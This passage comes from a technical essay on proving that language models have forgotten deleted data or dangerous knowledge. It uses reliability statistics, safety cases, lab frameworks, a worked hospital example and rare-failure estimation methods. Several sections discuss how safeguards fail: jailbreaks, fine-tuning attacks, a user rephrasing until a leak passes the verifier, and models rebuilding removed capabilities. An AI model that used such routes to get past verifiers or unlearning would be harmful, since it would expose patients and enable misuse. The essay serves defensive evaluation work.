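Two papers from 1993 explain why such measurements are out of reach. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, a system survives t hours without one with probability e^(−λt). To rule out a rate of λ or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs a failure-free period of

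t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹, this is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not avoid the need for an enormous amount of testing. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 demands, both fail together once in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent. Testing for independence at such low rates takes just as much testing. Experiments had also shown that programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Iyengar's judge models shared mistakes in the same way.

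Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a tester may reasonably believe after a clean test. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a system which has run t₀ hours without a failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only a 50% chance of another 1,000. Testers can therefore become confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if other evidence had almost convinced them of it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini examine several kinds of such evidence, including good development practice and the record of earlier systems, and conclude that even combined they don't justify this level of confidence for complex software.

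Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models, because an operator can sample millions of answers in parallel, whereas a flight controller has to run in something like real time. But more samples don't make up for unrepresentative prompts or a faulty leakage detector. Exact deletion avoids the problem because its guarantee comes from a proof, not a count of failures.

### Safety cases

Since no single test or proof is enough, safety engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. In England, NHS standards require safety cases from manufacturers of health software and from the organisations that deploy it.

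For the hospital, the main claim could be that staff won't learn Keller's diagnosis from the assistant. Part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't depend on her letter | Log of a retraining run without it | The hospital found every copy |
| Other documents rarely give her diagnosis away | Upper bound from sampled answers | The detector recognizes hints such as drug names |
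| Staff can reach only the tested version | Access records and a check of the server | Nobody restores an old version from a backup |

The third row has nothing to do with machine learning, but the main claim fails without it.

Writing down the assumptions also shows how much they can cost. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an answer leaks with probability at most y, and has no idea what happens otherwise. If x is the remaining doubt, here 5%, the probability that the next answer leaks could be as high as

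x + (1 − x) · y

For y = 1 in 10,000, this is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. Making y ten times smaller would barely change the result. Checking the detector or searching the archive for copies would help more, because that reduces x.

### What frontier laboratories require

Developers of frontier models apply similar reasoning to dangerous capabilities, but they set their own standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Before releasing such a model, the company must judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level, and a company body must approve that case before general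 release. Both frameworks set out a process and rely on the company's judgment, and neither sets a maximum rate of harmful answers.

Unlearning plays little part in these plans. OpenAI's examples of safeguards are monitoring use, restricting access to trusted customers, and making models refuse harmful tasks and resist attempts to get around the refusal. The experts who spoke to Gray and Smith likewise agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning and mostly relied on filters that suppress unwanted output. One reason was that removing information about bioweapons may also make a model worse at science in general.

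Laboratories filter dangerous material out of the data before training. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, the models it released with open weights in August 2025. According to the model card, the company reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had developed for GPT-4o. Refusals and monitoring offer little protection when weights are open, so OpenAI also tested what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It found that the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level. Most unlearning methods lack this kind of evidence, although it covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried.

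The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists filtering training data as a possible safeguard. Under the code, companies should make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The code doesn't specify how many training steps a safeguard has to withstand.

Experiments suggest that filtering dangerous text out of training data withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the post-training methods tested for comparison. But the filtered models could still use dangerous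 information when a prompt supplied it, so a developer whose model can search the web needs other safeguards.

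## Two deployments worked through with numbers

An operator can't determine how much testing is enough from these rules alone. The answer depends on how many queries the model will receive, how many failures the operator can accept, and whether the people asking are ordinary users or someone trying to extract the unlearned information.

### A hospital with 200 patients to delete

The first case is invented. A hospital has fine-tuned a model on patient notes and must delete 200 patients, Anna Keller among them. Staff send the model 100 queries a day about these patients, and the hospital wants fewer than one expected disclosure in ten years. That is 365,000 queries, so the disclosure rate has to stay below

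1 / 365,000 ≈ 2.7 per million

This target is fairly loose. At exactly one expected disclosure, the chance of at least one is still 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.14 per million.

The count also depends on the definition of a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure rate in the same way and compares three definitions. Counting missing refusals as failures raises a Gemma model's failure rate by 14.14 percentage points. Counting gibberish adds 6.10 points for GPT-OSS and almost nothing for Gemma. In the hospital's case, a correct guess at Keller's diagnosis should count as a disclosure, because the reader can't tell that the model guessed.

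If the hospital draws queries at random from those its staff will send, samples one answer to each and finds no leak, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives the required number of answers:

ln(20) / 0.00000274 ≈ 1.1 million

At 64 tokens per answer, a graphics processor that produces 10,000 tokens a second would generate the 1.1 million answers in about two hours. But a model well within the target can easily fail the test. If its true rate is one per million, it has only about a one-in-three chance of giving all clean answers.

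The evidence from a clean test is also weaker than its size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures it by how far a clean result shifts the odds between two possible failure rates, p and r · p, where r is below 1. After n clean answers, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about

e^(n · p · (1 − r))

If 1.1 million answers are all clean, the odds between a leak rate at the hospital's limit and one at half that limit shift by a factor of only 4.5. Kaur also calculates that testing with 100,000 prompts stops being useful when the higher rate is below 14 per million, because a clean result then can't even halve the odds. The hospital's limit is a fifth of that threshold.

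The main obstacle is getting enough queries. At 100 a day, the hospital would need 30 years to collect 1.1 million. At any query rate, an operator needs about three periods' worth of queries, all answered cleanly, to show at 95% confidence that it expects less than one failure per period. If all 36,500 answers in one year's log are clean, the hospital can still expect up to 30 disclosures in ten years. Sampling more answers to the same queries doesn't solve this, because the log may not contain the kind of query that causes a leak. The hospital can have another model write the missing queries, but the bound then applies to the queries that model writes, which may differ from what staff ask.

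Alternatively, the hospital could list 4,000 prompts, 20 for each patient, and require every one to meet the target. The result would then hold for any mix of these prompts, even if all 365,000 queries repeated the worst one. The correction for testing 4,000 prompts at once raises the number of clean answers to

ln(4,000 / 0.05) / 0.00000274 ≈ 4.1 million per prompt

or 16.5 billion in total. The same processor would need more than three years, and the leakage detector would have to read about a trillion tokens. A question that isn't on the list would still have no guarantee.

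### What the other guarantees allow

The table converts each guarantee into disclosures over the hospital's ten years.

| Guarantee | Limit over 365,000 queries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier calibrated to a 5% marginal failure rate | 18,250 unacceptable answers | Which patients they concern |
| Exact deletion of the fine-tuning data | None | What the base model and the retained notes reveal |
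| (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 times the reference model's disclosures, plus 3.65 | How much the reference model discloses |
| 36,500 clean answers to one year's queries | 30 disclosures | Changes in what staff ask |
| 1.1 million clean answers to representative queries | 1 disclosure | Whether the queries are representative |

A 5% failure rate sounds strict, but it allows five unacceptable answers a day, unless the hospital replaces rejected drafts with refusals.

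Even after exact deletion, a model could still name the right diagnosis by guessing or by drawing on a relative's notes. If it did so in one answer out of 1,000, it would make 365 disclosures in ten years.

An ε can't be converted directly into disclosures per year, because it limits the model's disclosure rate only relative to a reference model's rate, which the hospital would have to measure separately. If the reference model discloses once per million queries, ε = 1 limits the unlearned model to 2.7 per million, which just meets the target. But δ is added to the limit for every query, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ alone allows 3.65 expected disclosures a year. A δ of 10⁻⁸ would make this term negligible, but no such certificate exists for an edit to a whole language model.

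Differentially private fine-tuning works somewhat better here than the group privacy formula suggests. If the patient is the unit of privacy and ε is 1, that formula gives a useless factor of e²⁰⁰ for 200 patients at once. But expected disclosures add up patient by patient, so the hospital can compare each patient's disclosures with those of a model trained without that patient. The factor of 2.7 then holds for the total. Private fine-tuning does reduce the model's quality.

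### The combination that comes closest

No single guarantee reaches the target with real queries, but two measurements together can. Suppose the model writes one draft, a verifier checks it, and the user gets a fixed refusal if the verifier objects. A disclosure then requires two failures:

disclosure rate = Pr[draft leaks] · Pr[verifier misses the leak]

The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. It searches its archive for every copy of the 200 patients' notes and for mentions of these patients in other notes, and fine-tunes the base model again without them.
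2. Doctors write 368 answers that leak information, including indirect hints. If the verifier catches all of them, it misses at most 1% of such leaks, with 97.5% confidence.
3. The drafts may then leak up to 274 times per million. About 13,500 clean drafts, written in response to real queries, establish this with 97.5% confidence.

Together, the two results give the required 2.7 per million with 95% confidence. The hospital can collect 13,500 queries in four and a half months, instead of 30 years.

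People should read these drafts, because an automatic detector might miss the same drug names as the verifier, and the test would then show no leaks even though some still reach the user. Reading the drafts at 30 seconds each takes about 112 hours. The new fine-tuning run takes less time. In the DP2Unlearning experiments, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B again on TOFU took 96 minutes. Every answer also requires a verifier call, and if the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of harmless drafts, staff get about one needless refusal a day. Every later deletion produces a new model, so the 112 hours of reading must be repeated each time unless the hospital handles requests in batches.

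This plan avoids more than a million test queries by assuming that the verifier catches real leaks as reliably as it catches the ones doctors wrote. If it misses 10% of real leaks instead of 1%, the limit rises to ten disclosures. The assumption is plausible for a named diagnosis but less plausible for a hint that no doctor thought of. The plan also doesn't cover a curious colleague who keeps rephrasing a question about Keller until a leak gets past the verifier.

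### Estimating rare leaks with fewer samples

Most of the effort in testing goes into waiting for rare events. Several methods make these events more frequent, then calculate their original rate from the results.

Wu and Hilton (2024) stated the problem clearly in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied language models with one, two and four layers and asked how often a random input makes a given token the most probable next one. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods they compared could use only 65,536 runs.

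One of these methods, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the event more likely and gives each occurrence a lower weight. If the sampling makes an input 10,000 times as common, an event it causes counts as 1/10,000 of an event. Another method splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can't work when nobody can find an input that causes the event.

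Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate. Their alternative approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. It needs a model of how activations are distributed, and its theoretical guarantee holds only to the extent that this model is accurate. They too used only small transformers.

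Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full-size chat models. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, for which direct sampling would usually find no harmful answers. The estimate is right on average if the judge labels answers correctly, but any single estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that matters.

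A newer method reverses the training that made the failure rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, worked with versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. If M is the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it, they sample each token from a distribution given by

log p_α = log p_M + α · (log p_M − log p_N) − constant

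Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values push the model further toward insecure code. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5. ALE uses the token probabilities of these failures to estimate the slope of the log failure rate with respect to α, then extrapolates in a straight line to α = −1. Over that distance of 5.5, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimated failure rate threefold.

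Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers, and the rates went as low as a few per 100,000. The worst underestimate was too low by a factor of about eight. When failures took only one form, importance sampling on the same answers was about as accurate. But on one programming task, the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs that the real model wrote, and importance sampling put the failure rate at 1.3% of its true value.

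The hospital could try ALE before it destroys the old model, using that model as M and the retrained one as N. This would take about four million labelled answers for its 4,000 prompts, instead of 16.5 billion. But Reichherzer and colleagues tested short pieces of code rather than unlearning, and the hospital's target rate is several times lower than the lowest failure rate they measured. Reversing the deletion would also do little to amplify leaks of facts that both models infer from retained notes.

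These methods estimate the risk of a fixed prompt or of simple random inputs. Jones and colleagues extend their forecasts to prompts outside the test. They convert each prompt's probability p of a harmful answer into the score −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. From 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the chance that a specific harmful sentence would appear at least once in 10,000 to 500,000 queries, a range that includes the hospital's 365,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

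In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive output using only a model's answers, in some cases as few as 200. They generate prompts from random numbers and move in stages towards those that cause such output. The resulting probabilities apply to these artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

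| Method | What replaces the missing samples |
|---|---|
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Two parts of the activations vary independently |
| Staged search (Parulekar and Liu) | The fitted distribution of activations is right for rare cases |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The altered model produces every important kind of failure |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace |
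| Forecasts across prompts (Jones and colleagues) | The riskiest prompts follow one curve, and users' prompts resemble the tested ones |
| Artificial prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Nothing, unless the artificial prompts resemble real ones |

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without a guarantee of accuracy. The hospital can best use them to find the riskiest prompts, which it can then test directly. An estimate of one disclosure in ten years can't replace the bound if it may be wrong by a factor of ten.

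### When one user is enough

In the second case, a developer wants to remove knowledge that could help someone cause an epidemic. One harmful answer per million queries would be excellent for the hospital, but here that rate is a poor measure of the risk.

For the hospital, ten disclosures are about ten times as bad as one. With dangerous biology, a thousand harmful fragments sent to a thousand curious students may do no damage, while one complete answer to a capable and determined person could be catastrophic. That person's queries also won't be typical. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 had an estimated probability of five in a trillion of answering a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Rewording the question raised the estimate to 0.15%. A 95% chance of getting an answer would take about 600 billion attempts with the first wording and about 2,000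 with the second. If ordinary users never choose the second wording, it contributes nothing to the average rate.

A more suitable measure is the success rate of the best strategy available to an attacker with a budget of B queries:

risk = maximum over strategies s of Pr[s succeeds within B queries]

Sampling can't put an upper limit on this maximum, because nobody can list all the strategies. A developer can sample people instead. If 59 testers each try for as long as a real attacker would and all fail, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of similar people would succeed. That allows 50 successes among 1,000 attackers. To expect fewer than one, the developer would need about 3,000 testers, all of whom fail. Even then, real attackers might be more skilled than the testers or have better tools next year.

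Well-chosen attacks can be far more informative than ordinary prompts. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A developer therefore has to know how often the attack breaks models already known to be safe, and for dangerous biology there may be few of those. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real campaign.

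### Whether a model can rebuild what it lost

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even if the developer removes every dangerous document's influence, the capability may remain. Unlearning acts on specific knowledge, such as a fact or a procedure, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost a description of a software exploit may work out the exploit again from basic programming concepts, and one that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might propose another. To rule this out, the developer would also have to remove the harmless knowledge, which doctors, vaccine researchers and security engineers need.

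They add that a model without dangerous knowledge may also fail to recognize danger. For example, a model that no longer knows what a security vulnerability looks like may not avoid creating one. They conclude that unlearning is much better suited to removing identifiable data than to controlling capabilities, for which it can be only one safeguard among several.

This problem differs from relearning, which recovers knowledge still in the parameters and which a more thorough deletion could prevent. A model could rebuild missing knowledge even after exact deletion. Barez and colleagues support this part of their argument with examples but do not measure how often rebuilding happens. The strength of the argument probably depends on what knowledge is missing. A model that reasons well can reconstruct what follows from general principles, but it cannot deduce the result of an experiment it has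 never read about, and much of biology consists of experimental results.

Filtering the training data offers a partial test, because a filtered model never learned the removed material and so has nothing hidden to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers related to the hazardous topics. About one in twelve training documents contained at least two of these terms and counted as suspicious. The strong filter discarded all of them. A weaker version used a classifier to return the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

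The filtered models scored low on questions about the removed topics, although they kept much other scientific knowledge and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. If they could easily have rebuilt the removed knowledge from what remained, they should have scored higher. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Barez and colleagues' argument, at least for models with 6.9 billion parameters and mostly factual questions. It is weaker evidence about a much larger model that can reason at length about a practical problem.

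According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted topic more in larger models than in smaller ones. This is some evidence that larger models are not better at making up for the missing data, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters. It was also an open question whether filtering is equally durable in models trained on genomes and proteins, even though developers already rely on it there. For example, Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

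Other results from O'Brien and colleagues fit Barez and colleagues' view better. The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt, so they evidently lacked the facts but not the ability to work with them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful topics. It complemented filtering, but no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

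Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer who decides to filter afterwards has to repeat the whole pretraining run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.
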